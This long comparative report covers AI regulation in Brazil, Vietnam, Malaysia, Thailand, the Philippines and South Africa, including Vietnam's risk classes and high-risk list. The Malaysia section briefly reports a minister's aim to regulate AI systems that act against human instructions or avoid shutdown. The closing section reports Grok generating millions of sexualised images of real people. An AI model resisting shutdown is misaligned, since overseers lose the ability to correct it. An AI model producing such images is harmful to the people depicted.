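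Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, issued in March 2025, replaced a shorter text from 2020. It bans systems that leave no room for human review, predict reoffending from a defendant's personality, or read emotions from faces and voices. Tools that weigh evidence or apply the law to the facts count as high-risk and need audits and continuous monitoring, while tools that transcribe hearings or summarise files count as low-risk. Judges may use commercial chatbots as an aid, but they remain responsible for every ruling and may not enter confidential files. They can decide whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped to write it, so a litigant may never know to contest its use.

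The resolution binds all courts except the Supreme Court, which the Council does not supervise. The Council's authority to issue it comes from the constitution. When judges resisted the Council's ban on hiring their relatives, the Supreme Court upheld the ban and confirmed that the Council could make such rules without a statute.

Doctors have had AI rules since 26 August 2026, when Resolution 2,454 of the Federal Council of Medicine took effect. According to TozziniFreire's summary, doctors may use AI for support but must make the final decisions on diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, and an AI system may not give any of these directly to a patient. Hospitals and clinics that build or buy AI must set up their own safety and quality procedures. The Council's power comes from a 1957 statute and extends only as far as medical licensing. It can discipline a doctor who lets a program deliver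 a cancer diagnosis, but it has no authority over the developer of a general chatbot, so a patient who types in symptoms at home can still get an answer without a doctor.

The telecoms regulator, Anatel, took a lighter approach. Article 40 of its general regulation of April 2025 requires operators that use AI to respect eight principles, among them reliability, pluralism and sustainability. Compliance would be hard to check in some cases, such as whether software that predicts network faults is sufficiently pluralist. Demarest notes that Anatel is considering more specific oversight of high-risk systems. The securities commission is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 it set up a technology division whose tasks include guidelines on advanced analytical tools, but this imposes no AI duties on brokers or fund managers.

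### Which of these instruments bind

| Instrument | Type | Who must comply | Main consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian AI Strategy (science ministry, 2021) | Guidance | Nobody | None |
| Order against Meta (ANPD, July 2024) | Binding order to one firm | Meta | R$50,000 a day |
| Deepfake rules (TSE, 2024 and 2026) | Binding rule | Campaigns, platforms and AI providers | Loss of candidacy or seat; liability for platforms |
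| AI principles for telecoms (Anatel, April 2025) | Binding rule, in general terms | Telecoms operators | Anatel's ordinary penalties |
| Resolution 615 (National Justice Council, March 2025) | Binding rule | Courts and judges, except the Supreme Court | Discipline |
| Resolution 2,454 (Federal Council of Medicine, February 2026) | Binding rule | Doctors and medical institutions | Discipline, up to loss of a doctor's licence |
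| AI sandbox (ANPD, 2026) | Voluntary trial | Three selected companies | Specific to the trial |

Brazil relies on binding rules from regulators far more than India or Indonesia does. Its regulators or courts have written binding rules in four fields, and it has little AI guidance of any importance. India has its labelling rules of February 2026 and any requirements the Reserve Bank places on banks, while Indonesia has its regulation on AI in electronic commerce. Most other AI policy in both countries is guidance.

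The difference comes more from institutions than from any AI policy. Brazil's 1988 constitution and later statutes gave its courts and agencies wide powers to make rules, and these bodies applied those powers to AI.

### Quick and expert, but patchy

Defenders of this approach can point to its speed. The ANPD took six days to act against Meta, while Bill 2338 has been in Congress since 2023. The regulators also know their fields. Doctors are better placed than senators to decide when a patient should hear a diagnosis from a person, and the electoral court can revise its deepfake rules every two years based on the last campaign. In 2024, businesses pressed the Senate to rely on existing regulators instead of a new central agency. Zanatta and Rielli support that arrangement but also want a general law that sets the same basic rights in every sector.

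The case for the bill is strongest where no regulator is responsible. No authority supervises how private employers use software to sort job applicants, although the bill treats this as high-risk. A rejected applicant can request a review under the data law, but it need not involve a human. The ANPD can examine the personal data that goes into general-purpose models, and the TSE can restrict the models during campaigns, but nobody in Brazil is responsible for checking whether a new model could help someone write malware. The bill addresses systemic risk from such models, but it would fill this gap only in part because Gomes removed the duty to look for foreseeable risks before release.

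Other areas have too many rules. A hospital that buys a program to read X-rays has to satisfy the medical council's resolution, the health agency's rules on medical software, and the data law's conditions for using health records. If the health agency wants the supplier to keep the images for later checks and the ANPD wants them deleted, the hospital has nobody to ask which demand comes first. The SIA would exist partly to settle such conflicts.

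Others object that no legislature approved these rules. Congress did pass the statutes behind most of them, but many of those statutes are decades old, and the deputies who voted for the 1997 Elections Law did not have cloned voices in mind. Congress can suspend executive rules that exceed the executive's powers, and Liberal Party legislators have tried to use this power. Fleck and Martins count 26 requests from them to block two recent decrees that update the internet statute. The power covers only the executive, so it doesn't apply to the electoral court or the National Justice Council. To change the deepfake rules, legislators would have to pass a statute.

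Bill 2338 might do this by accident, because its clause reserving the regulation of online content to specific legislation would let platforms argue that the electoral court can no longer write such rules by itself. The court would probably reply that the Elections Law is specific legislation. The clause could also hinder any attempt by the ANPD to regulate how platforms use AI to recommend posts.

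Objections that these rules lack democratic approval are also weaker when they come from Congress, which could have replaced any of the rules but has not voted. A vote would change little at first. Barbieri Advogados compares the bill with the 2018 data law, which produced its first significant penalty five years after Congress passed it, and estimates that real enforcement of an AI statute might not begin until 2030 even if the bill had become law in 2026.

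## Vietnam's AI law and the decrees that fill it in

Vietnam's science ministry published its first voluntary AI principles in 2024, and the National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025. Brazil's AI bill, by comparison, has been in Congress since 2023. Vietnam's assembly could finish quickly in part because it left most of the detail to the government, which supplied much of it in the six months after the law took effect on 1 March 2026.

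### From voluntary principles to a statute

In June 2024 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Decision 1290, which sets out nine principles for people who research and develop AI, on subjects such as transparency, safety, privacy and accountability. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins classes the decision as a non-binding guideline. Developers faced no penalty for ignoring it, just as Indonesian firms faced none for ignoring Indonesia's 2023 ethics circular.

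The Law on Digital Technology Industry, which the assembly passed in June 2025, was the first Vietnamese statute to address AI. It mainly concerns software, chips, investment incentives and digital assets, but its Chapter IV set principles for AI, sorted systems by risk and required labels on some AI products. The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026 and was in force for two months. Legislators had already passed a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025.

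Article 33 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) annuls all of Chapter IV of the older law and four shorter provisions elsewhere in it, so firms do not have to reconcile two sets of risk classes. This supports Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework*, which states that the new law replaces the older AI provisions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note from the end of March, states instead that the older provisions continue to apply alongside the new law.

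The rest of the 2025 law is still in force, and Article 20 of the AI Law lists the digital technology industry rules among the sources of incentives for AI firms. A start-up may therefore need to read both laws. In its implementation plan, the government told ministries to check existing rules, particularly the 2025 law, for overlaps, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.

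### What the law requires

The law gives most duties to two kinds of firm. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, even if another firm built it. A deployer uses the system in its professional or commercial work. If a clinic in Hanoi buys a scanning program from a Korean company, the company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. The law does not cover systems that serve only defence, security or cryptography.

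| Risk level | Test in the statute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | The system could cause significant damage to life, health, rights, public interests or national security | A conformity assessment before use, risk management, data quality controls, logs, human oversight and notice to the science ministry |
| Medium | The system could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or its output | Notice to the ministry, transparency, and explanations when officials ask for them |
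| Low | Everything else | Explanations if there are signs of a violation |

A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the requirements for its class. Providers of high-risk systems can usually do it themselves, but for some systems the Prime Minister can require certification by an outside body.

Other duties apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Providers must ensure people know when they are talking to a machine and put a machine-readable mark in AI-made audio, images and video. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes of real people or events. They must also warn the public when AI-made content, including text, could mislead people about what is real. The definition in India's labelling rules leaves out text. Article 7 bans some acts outright, such as using AI to exploit children or disabling the means by which humans control a system.

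Deployers carry most of the financial risk. Under Article 29, the deployer must compensate anyone injured by a high-risk system, even if everyone followed the rules. A hospital would have to compensate a patient hurt by a properly run surgical robot, unless the patient caused the injury on purpose or an emergency or natural disaster caused it. The hospital could recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract allowed it.

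The law protects people whom AI turns down less. It defines an "affected person" broadly enough to include a rejected loan applicant, and it requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to publish a general description of how those systems work. But unlike Brazil's bill, it doesn't give the applicant a right to contest the result or have a human review it.

The law applies to foreign firms that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) said in June that nobody had clarified how this applied to services sold from abroad.

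### How a provider classifies a system

Every provider has to classify its system under rules that come from several levels of government. This would include, for example, a company that sells banks a model for deciding loan applications.

From 1 March 2026, Article 10 of the law required the company to classify a new product itself before putting it into service. If the risk was medium or high, it also had to prepare a dossier and notify the science ministry through an online portal. But the law does not explain when damage to someone's interests, such as the damage from a wrongly refused loan, becomes "significant". Nobody had specified what belonged in the dossier, and the portal did not exist. The company's best option was to use its right to ask the ministry for guidance.

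Decree 142, the government's main set of implementing rules, followed two months later. Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI* records that consultation opened on 9 February and that the government adopted the decree on 30 April, effective the next day. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reported its release on 7 May, almost a week after it took effect.

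Under the decree, a company's dossier must describe the AI system, its purpose, the people it affects, its main input data and the measures against risk, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The company need not reveal its source code or raw training data, and it can reuse the impact assessment that data protection law requires. It then declares its classification on the portal, which issues an identification code automatically. No official has to approve the classification, though the company is legally responsible for its accuracy. The ministry's planned self-classification tool will be optional and won't add an approval step, according to Index.vn.

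The decree also narrowed the high-risk class. Under Article 6, which Nam Dương reproduces in the newspaper article *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a system is high-risk only if it appears on a list that the Prime Minister issues. No list existed when the decree took effect. Read literally, Article 6 meant that no AI system in Vietnam was high-risk between 1 May and 15 August 2026, however much damage it could do.

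Article 6 also exempts AI models from classification unless they form part of a specific system. A foreign laboratory that only supplies a model to Vietnamese firms therefore has nothing to classify, but a firm that builds a chatbot on that model must classify the chatbot. Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model* describes an earlier draft that set strict transparency, safety and intellectual property standards for companies deploying powerful general-purpose models. The assembly dropped those standards, so a general chatbot is probably a medium-risk system, and its provider's main duties are to disclose that it is AI and to mark its output.

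The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on 30 June and in force since 15 August, finally supplied the list, which names 46 systems.

| Field | Number of systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31, including 25 specific to aviation | Software that clears aircraft to land without a controller's approval |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Software that stops benefit payments when it suspects fraud |
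| Education | 3 | Software that marks exams and produces the official grade |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | Software that approves or refuses larger loans by itself |
| Court proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

The loan model is on the list only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the central bank, the State Bank of Vietnam. The same product could therefore be high-risk at one bank and not at another where an officer signs every decision, even if the officer never disagrees with the model. The provider has to know how each customer will use the model before classifying it. If a bank later removes the officer, it must work with the provider to classify the system again.

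A bank needs the threshold to know which of its loans count. The State Bank would normally set such a figure in a circular, which is binding in Vietnam and adds one more level to the chain. It is unclear whether the State Bank has set one for this purpose.

The list also settles most of the question about foreign firms. Under this rule, a foreign company would need an office or a representative in Vietnam only if it supplied a system that requires outside certification, and only a handful of the 46 systems do. They include the biometric system for court cases and four systems in ethnic affairs and religion, which do state work such as distributing public money or classifying people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. The list also largely settles an earlier worry about certifiers. In May, *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), a note from another law firm, VCI Legal, warned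 that it was unclear which organisations had a licence to assess systems, but providers of most listed systems can assess their own.

However, the list does not reliably reflect how dangerous systems are. It covers software that assigns aircraft to parking stands but not software that sorts job applicants or detects cancer in scans. One likely reason is that ministries supplied entries for their own fields and some were more thorough than others. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the stricter duties apply only to listed systems. A program that misses tumours may clearly meet the statute's test of significant damage to health, but its maker can lawfully classify it as medium- or low-risk.

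The portal was the last part of the system to be put in place. *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report by the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, announced the portal's opening on 28 August, almost six months after the law first required providers to use it. The portal accepts classification notices, incident reports and applications to join supervised trials.

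### How much worked on the first day

MoFo calls the AI Law "a framework law". Seventeen of its 35 articles, including six of the seven on risk classes and the duties that go with them, end by requiring the government to work out the details.

On 1 March 2026, only the parts of the law that needed no further rules could be used. The bans in Article 7 applied, providers of new chatbots had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, and officials could order a firm to suspend a dangerous system. The rule on compensation applied, though a court would have had to decide for itself which systems were high-risk. The duties to mark AI-made files and assess high-risk systems depended on rules that did not yet exist.

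Firms with existing systems had even less to do. Article 35 gives providers and deployers of systems that were operating before 1 March 2026 until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. VCI Legal wrote that the decree's labelling duties applied with no grace period. That seems right for services that started after the law took effect, but Article 35 should prevail for older ones because a decree ranks below a statute.

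The Prime Minister then granted more time than the assembly had. Under Decision 33, the 2027 deadlines also cover any listed system that was operating before 15 August 2026, and a listed system that starts within the following six months has until 1 March 2027, so no listed system has had to meet the high-risk duties yet. A bank that introduced automatic lending on 14 August 2026 has until September 2027, but a bank that did so two days later has only until March.

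The extension is fair to firms, since nobody could prepare for a list that did not exist, but its legal basis is less clear. Article 13 requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes into service, and Article 35 excuses only systems already operating when the law took effect. The Prime Minister's decision ranks below the law, but no firm has a reason to complain about extra time, and Vietnamese courts could not annul the decision.

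By early December 2026 the law was much more usable than in March. A provider can now look up its system on the list, prepare a dossier and file it. It also has deadlines for reporting a serious incident, which are 72 hours if the incident is urgent and five working days otherwise, with a follow-up report within 15 days.

### Fines and enforcement

Article 29 leaves the size of the fines to a government decree, but Decree 142 contains no fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by AesirX, which sells compliance software. The earlier draft included fines linked to a company's revenue.

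In November the government did set fines for the wider digital technology industry. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) reports that Decree 401 caps them at 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million dong, or about $7,600, for organisations. It describes offences such as failing to supply data to an industry database and unlawfully obstructing other people's work on hardware or software. It describes no breaches of the AI Law, such as misclassifying a system or failing to label a deepfake.

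It is unclear whether the government has issued the decree on fines that Article 29 calls for. Any fines it sets will probably be small for a large company. Báo Văn Hóa's *Phạt hành chính có thể tăng lên 1,5 tỉ đồng* (2026) puts the general ceiling on administrative fines for organisations at 2 billion dong, or about $76,000, and reports a proposal to raise it to 3 billion. Brazil's bill would allow fines of up to R$50 million, more than a hundred times Vietnam's present ceiling.

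In the meantime, officials can also demand that a provider reclassify a system, and they can suspend a system if its provider was dishonest about the risk. For a company with many Vietnamese customers, a suspension would cost far more than a fine of $76,000, just as the interruption to Meta's AI features in Brazil mattered more than the daily penalty. So far there is no well-known case of officials using these powers. The portal is supposed to show how they deal with violations, so cases should become easier to find.

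### Whether the statute was worth it

Officials present the law as good for both safety and investment. In July, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026) described the list as a basis for supervising systems that may seriously affect people's rights or national security. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026) reports that the ministry is developing risk-based rules while encouraging international companies to invest more in research, training and infrastructure. The law devotes ten articles to infrastructure, data, skills and support for firms, more than it devotes to risk.

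The investment argument is hard to test, since companies choose a country for many reasons and the rules are only months old. The legal argument is stronger, because a ministry could not have used guidelines to make hospitals pay for injuries that were nobody's fault, and Decision 1290 gave it no power to suspend a product. In 2024 India's IT ministry tried, without a statute behind it, to control which AI models could launch, and had to give up within two weeks. A similar order in Vietnam would at least have a legal basis if the system was dangerous.

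Many of the complaints concern missing detail. When the law took effect, Tran Van Tri of the legal database LuatVietnam wanted more specific guidance on intellectual property, labelling and liability, according to Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*. The decree has since provided much of the guidance on labelling. But a company that launched a product in April had to classify it without a list or portal. The government could have avoided this by delaying the law's start until its decree was ready.

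Compliance does not look very expensive for most firms. Low-risk systems need no dossier, and the decree keeps many office tools, internal programs and games out of the higher risk classes. The law promises small firms help with the cost of assessments. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that qualifying Vietnamese generative AI systems can get legal protection during testing. Nobody seems to have published figures on what firms spend, and firms with the heaviest duties have until 2027 to meet them.

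A more lasting objection is that the law gives officials too much discretion. The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* criticises broad terms such as "national interest". The list has largely solved this problem for risk classes, because a provider can check whether its system is on it, but the bans have no such list. Article 7 forbids fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, and Vietnamese courts already jail people for criticising the state online. An official could interpret the ban to cover a satirical AI video of a minister. Systems that serve the internal work of Communist Party, defence and security agencies are also exempt from publishing information on the portal, according to Viet An Law, a Vietnamese law firm.

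A framework law falls between guidance and a complete statute. The legislature approves binding duties, but the executive decides how many firms they cover. Vietnam's Prime Minister could add recruitment software to the high-risk list without asking the assembly, which would be useful if the software began to cause harm. He could also remove automatic lending, and the assembly set no minimum that the list must cover. In Brazil, according to Leitão, deputies close to the technology companies wanted to leave risk classes to later regulation to weaken the AI bill. Vietnam's legislators also left risk classes to later regulation. Their law took effect within three months of the vote, but the high-risk class was not defined until August.

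## Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and South Africa

Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and South Africa had apparently passed no AI statute by early December 2026. All four rely on older laws about personal data and online content, and the first three have also published AI guidance for firms. Vietnam is still unusual among middle-income states in having an AI statute in force.

| Country | Main AI guidance | Older statute it leans on most | Bill or policy in progress | Position in early December 2026 |
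|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | AI Governance Bill | Not yet before parliament; expected by March 2027 |
| Thailand | Guidelines for executives (2023) and on generative AI (2024) | Personal Data Protection Act 2019 | Draft principles for an AI law (2025) | Apparently still no statute |
| Philippines | Privacy commission's Advisory 2024-04 (2024) | Data Privacy Act 2012 | Several bills in both houses | Executive order signed in November 2026; no statute |
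| South Africa | None for firms; a policy framework for the government (2024) | Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 | National AI policy | Minister withdrew the draft in April 2026; progress since then is unclear |

### Malaysia's guidelines and planned bill

According to Putra, Dave Laksono, the legislator who argued for an Indonesian AI bill on 17 November 2026, cited Malaysia as a neighbour with a *payung hukum terperinci* (detailed legal umbrella) for AI. That description fits Malaysia's guidance better than its legislation, because Malaysia had not yet passed an AI statute. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that a week later the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was still telling parliament in Kuala Lumpur what the AI Governance Bill would do.

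Malaysia's science ministry launched its AI guidelines on 20 September 2024. They contain seven principles, from fairness to the "pursuit of human benefit and happiness", with separate advice for people who use AI, officials who make policy on it, and firms that design or supply it. Suppliers can therefore find what applies to them more easily than in Indonesia's nine values. Like those values, the guidelines carry no penalties.

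Malaysia's government handles AI cases under older laws. The Communications and Multimedia Act makes it an offence to send obscene or false content online in order to annoy or harass someone, and officials also used communications law to restrict Grok in January 2026. The offence applies more readily to the person who posts a deepfake than to the company whose tool made it. The Personal Data Protection Act 2010 covers companies but exempts the federal and state governments, so it does not help someone who is wrongly denied a benefit by a ministry's software.

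In June 2026 Gobind described the planned bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws (The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind*, 2026). Ministers have since described its contents piece by piece. It would cover developers and deployers throughout a system's life (The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework*, 2026). High-risk systems would need testing and human oversight (The Star's *Gobind: High-risk AI systems to face stricter safeguards under new Bill*, 2026). Developers of chatbots for children would have to build in content filters and assess the risks regularly (The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry*, 2026).

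Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026) reports that Gobind went further on 28 October, saying he wants the bill to deal with AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down. This is Malaysia's most distinctive idea. Vietnam's law forbids people to disable the means by which humans control a system, but Malaysia's bill would also cover systems that escape control by themselves. The minister was describing an aim, so it is hard to tell how such a clause would work. Somebody would have to test for the behaviour, which the AI safety institute the government is developing could do.

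The bill would also create a system for reporting AI incidents, which officials would use to spot patterns and adjust the safeguards. One of Gobind's examples is children who become emotionally dependent on AI companions. If the bill requires firms to report incidents, Malaysia could collect better evidence than India's planned database of voluntary reports would provide, but Gobind did not specify in his remarks to parliament whether reporting would be mandatory.

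On 10 September Gobind expected to table the bill that quarter, or by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October he mentioned only early 2027. Haizan (2026), in *Kerajaan Bakal Bentang RUU AI, Fahmi Mahu Teknologi Berkembang Tanpa Jejas Keselamatan*, reports that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, regards the drafting of the Online Safety Act 2025 as the model for this bill. Parliament passed that act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. At the same pace, an AI act passed in March 2027 would take effect around April 2028.

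### Thailand's guidelines and draft principles

The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a public body under Thailand's digital ministry, writes most of the country's general AI guidance. It published guidelines for executives on how to organise oversight of AI inside a company in 2023, and a guide to generative AI in 2024. It also runs a clinic that advises organisations on how to apply the guidance. This is more practical help than most firms in India or Indonesia get from a list of principles.

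In July 2026 the ETDA held a five-day AI Governance Week in Bangkok. According to a ThaiPR.net press release, *ถอดบทเรียน "AIGW 2026"* (2026), the event had more than 1,000 visitors, 24,000 online viewers and 77 speakers from 53 organisations. Attendance is a poor measure of compliance, however, and nobody seems to have counted the firms that follow the guidelines.

Thai officials have been drafting AI legislation since 2022. One early draft was a decree with risk classes like the EU's, and another was a law to promote AI. In 2025 the ETDA combined the two in draft principles for a single law and asked the public to comment. Under these principles, each sector regulator, rather than the statute, would list the banned and high-risk uses of AI in its field, whereas Vietnam leaves its high-risk list to the Prime Minister. A field without a regulator, such as recruitment, might therefore end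 up without a list.

The principles also address whether the acts of an AI system bind the person who uses it, a question the four main states have mostly left alone. Suppose a restaurant's purchasing program orders 1,000 sacks of rice instead of 10. Under the Thai proposal, the restaurant could not escape the contract merely because a program had made it. It might escape if it could not have foreseen the program's behaviour and the rice dealer knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. Guidance could not settle the matter, because a judge needs a rule of law to decide whether a contract binds somebody. The question will come up more often as firms let AI agents buy and sell for them.

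Forecasts of a Thai law have been too optimistic. Chaiyaporn (2025) wrote in *Thailand's New AI Laws*, a business guide in the Chiang Rai Times, that the country was close to settling its rules, and expected enforcement from 2026. By September 2026, *Thailand's AI Policy* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) described a government effort that "reaches well beyond a single AI law". Thailand also held a general election in February 2026, which probably did not help the draft, as it had not yet reached parliament.

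Thailand's data protection law has had more effect in the meantime. In November 2025 the country's data protection regulator ordered the World identity project to stop scanning irises and delete the data of about 1.2 million people. Brazil's data authority had already restricted the project. The Thai case concerned data collection more than AI, and the statute is weaker on how data is used after collection, as it gives people no express right to contest an automated decision.

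### The Philippine privacy commission and the bills in Congress

The Philippines has the most demanding guidance of the four. The National Privacy Commission's *Guidelines on the Application of Republic Act No. 10173* (2024), issued on 19 December, explain how the Data Privacy Act applies to any AI system that processes personal data, including during training and testing. An organisation must be able to explain what the system is for, which factors it considers and how it affects people. It must monitor the system for bias and remains responsible for the work of its contractors. The commission also forbids "AI washing", or exaggerating AI's role to people's detriment.

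The commission wrote that personal data remain legally protected even when they are public, so a company that trains a model on public posts still needs a lawful basis. Brazil's authority challenged Meta on this point. The commission also wrote that people must be able to contest an automated decision that puts their rights at significant risk, and that somebody with "the necessary competence and authority" must be able to intervene. Indonesia's January draft apparently set no such standard for reviewers.

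It is less certain that a court would enforce all of the advisory. The commission normally makes binding rules in circulars and publishes its interpretations in advisories, and this advisory has no penalty clause. It does cite the commission's legal powers, which is normally a sign of a binding rule. But one of the two powers allows the commission to publish guides to the law and the other to make regulations, so the citation does not settle whether the advisory is binding. Much of the advisory restates the Data Privacy Act, and a firm that ignored those parts would risk the Act's penalties. The right to contest a decision is more open to challenge, because the Act expressly entitles people to information about automated decisions but does not clearly let them overturn one.

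The commission does have one binding tool for finding out who uses such systems. Its Circular 2022-04 requires organisations to register their data processing systems and to notify it of automated decision-making or profiling, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's handbook *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. India and Indonesia have no comparable register. The handbook, last reviewed in January 2025, also reports that the commission has taken enforcement action on AI, but the examples it gives are guidance and circulars, which are not enforcement. A better example came later that year, when the commission ordered the World project to stop collecting data in the Philippines.

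Outside privacy, AI governance in the Philippines is more confused. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) describes efforts scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. The cybercrime agency, for example, led the move to block Grok in January 2026.

The Philippine Congress has many proposals to organize AI governance but has passed none of them. MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a reposted news article, lists one Senate bill and five House bills that would create a national AI council. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) identifies one of those House bills, House Bill 3195, as one of two bills that list five basic rights of Filipinos in relation to AI. In July, around 60 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended a House session on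 a proposed Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. According to Philstar.com's *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), this bill does more to promote AI development than to restrict it, with money for researchers' computing and support for small businesses and schools.

Not all the lawyers who write about these bills welcome them. Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, argues that Congress is trying to regulate an AI economy that the country does not have. The country instead has an outsourcing industry of call centres and back offices, which employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and produced 7.4 per cent of national income, and AI is taking over its routine work. Ferrer's argument is a good objection to copying rules for model developers. It is less persuasive against rules for firms that use AI, because AI already affects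 hiring and credit decisions in the Philippines, as Tupaz and his co-authors point out.

In November Senator Erwin Tulfo filed a bill closer to Ferrer's concern. It would amend the Labor Code to protect workers from displacement by AI (Servallos, 2026, *Bill vs AI job displacement filed*). Such a law could bind a Manila call centre that replaces its own staff, but it would have much less power over an American bank that ends its contract with the call centre and uses a chatbot in the United States.

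Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026 to adopt a national AI governance framework and create the National Artificial Intelligence Council. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) reports that the framework covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and enabling resources. The council reports directly to the president, and his Executive Secretary chairs it, whereas the IT minister chairs India's group. Esguerra's *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce* (2026) reports that a business advisory council had asked Marcos for an AI task force in August.

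President Marcos's spokeswoman said the aim of his order to adopt a national AI framework was "unified direction", according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026), which links the order to the voluntary AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Among these cases, the order comes closest to the presidential regulation that Indonesia has not signed. It can make departments coordinate, but it cannot create new offences or fines for private firms. It also gives Congress less reason to hurry, since the president has now created a council much like the one that several bills propose. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in June 2028. Marcos's term ends the same month, and his successor could then revoke the order.

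### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa has had trouble producing even a non-binding text. In August 2024 its communications department published a National AI Policy Framework, a plan for a policy that set aims for skills, infrastructure and ethics but gave firms almost nothing to follow. The department published the draft policy for comment in April 2026. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, which would have taken South Africa well beyond guidance if Parliament had passed the necessary law.

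The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within weeks because its reference list contained academic articles that did not exist. He thought somebody had most likely used AI to produce the references and nobody had checked them. The false references did not make the proposals wrong, but the department could hardly defend a document that had skipped the checks it wants hospitals and banks to make on AI output. It is not clear how far a replacement had got by December 2026.

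South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is stronger on automated decisions than some newer AI rules elsewhere. Section 71 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated profiling and substantially affect someone, including profiles of creditworthiness or performance at work. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank must give the applicant a chance to object and enough information about the underlying logic to do so. Vietnam's AI law, passed twelve years later, does not require either.

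Section 71 does not expressly require a human to reconsider an automated decision, and a bank can argue that it falls outside the section if an officer signs each refusal. The Information Regulator, which enforces the Act, can impose fines of up to 10 million rand (about $600,000). It fined the justice department 5 million rand in July 2023 after the department failed to protect its data, but there seems to be no well-known fine for a breach of section 71. Without guidance or decided cases, a firm has to work out for itself how much of a model's logic it must explain.

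### States that went straight to a statute

By contrast, Kazakhstan, an upper-middle-income country, legislated without first spending years on voluntary rules for firms. Its government approved a plan for developing AI in 2024, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a general AI law on 17 November 2025. The law took effect in January 2026, several weeks before Vietnam's. Kazakhstan's law sorts systems by risk, requires labels on synthetic content and bans uses such as social scoring and manipulation. Peru legislated even earlier, in July 2023, with a short law of principles to promote AI. Its government did not issue the detailed regulation until September 2025, so Peruvian firms had few specific duties under the law for more than two years.

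## How far guidance can be enforced

In January 2026, India, Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Brazil used older laws to act against xAI's chatbot Grok, which was making sexual images of real people. Grok works inside Elon Musk's social network X, where users could ask it to undress the person in a photograph. None of the five countries had an AI law like the one that took effect in Kazakhstan that month.

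### One chatbot, five governments

*X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, or about 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show minors.

| Country | First formal step in 2026 | Legal basis | What the company conceded | Period without access |
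|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January: notice to X | IT Act 2000 and the 2021 intermediary rules | Removed the posts officials had flagged, deleted 600 accounts and promised stronger safeguards | None |
| Malaysia | 3 January: notice to X and xAI | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Told officials that the required safeguards were in place | 11 to 23 January |
| Indonesia | 10 January: block | Article 9 of Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Promised in writing to tighten safeguards, limit some features and respond to incidents | 10 January to 1 February, when a conditional return began |
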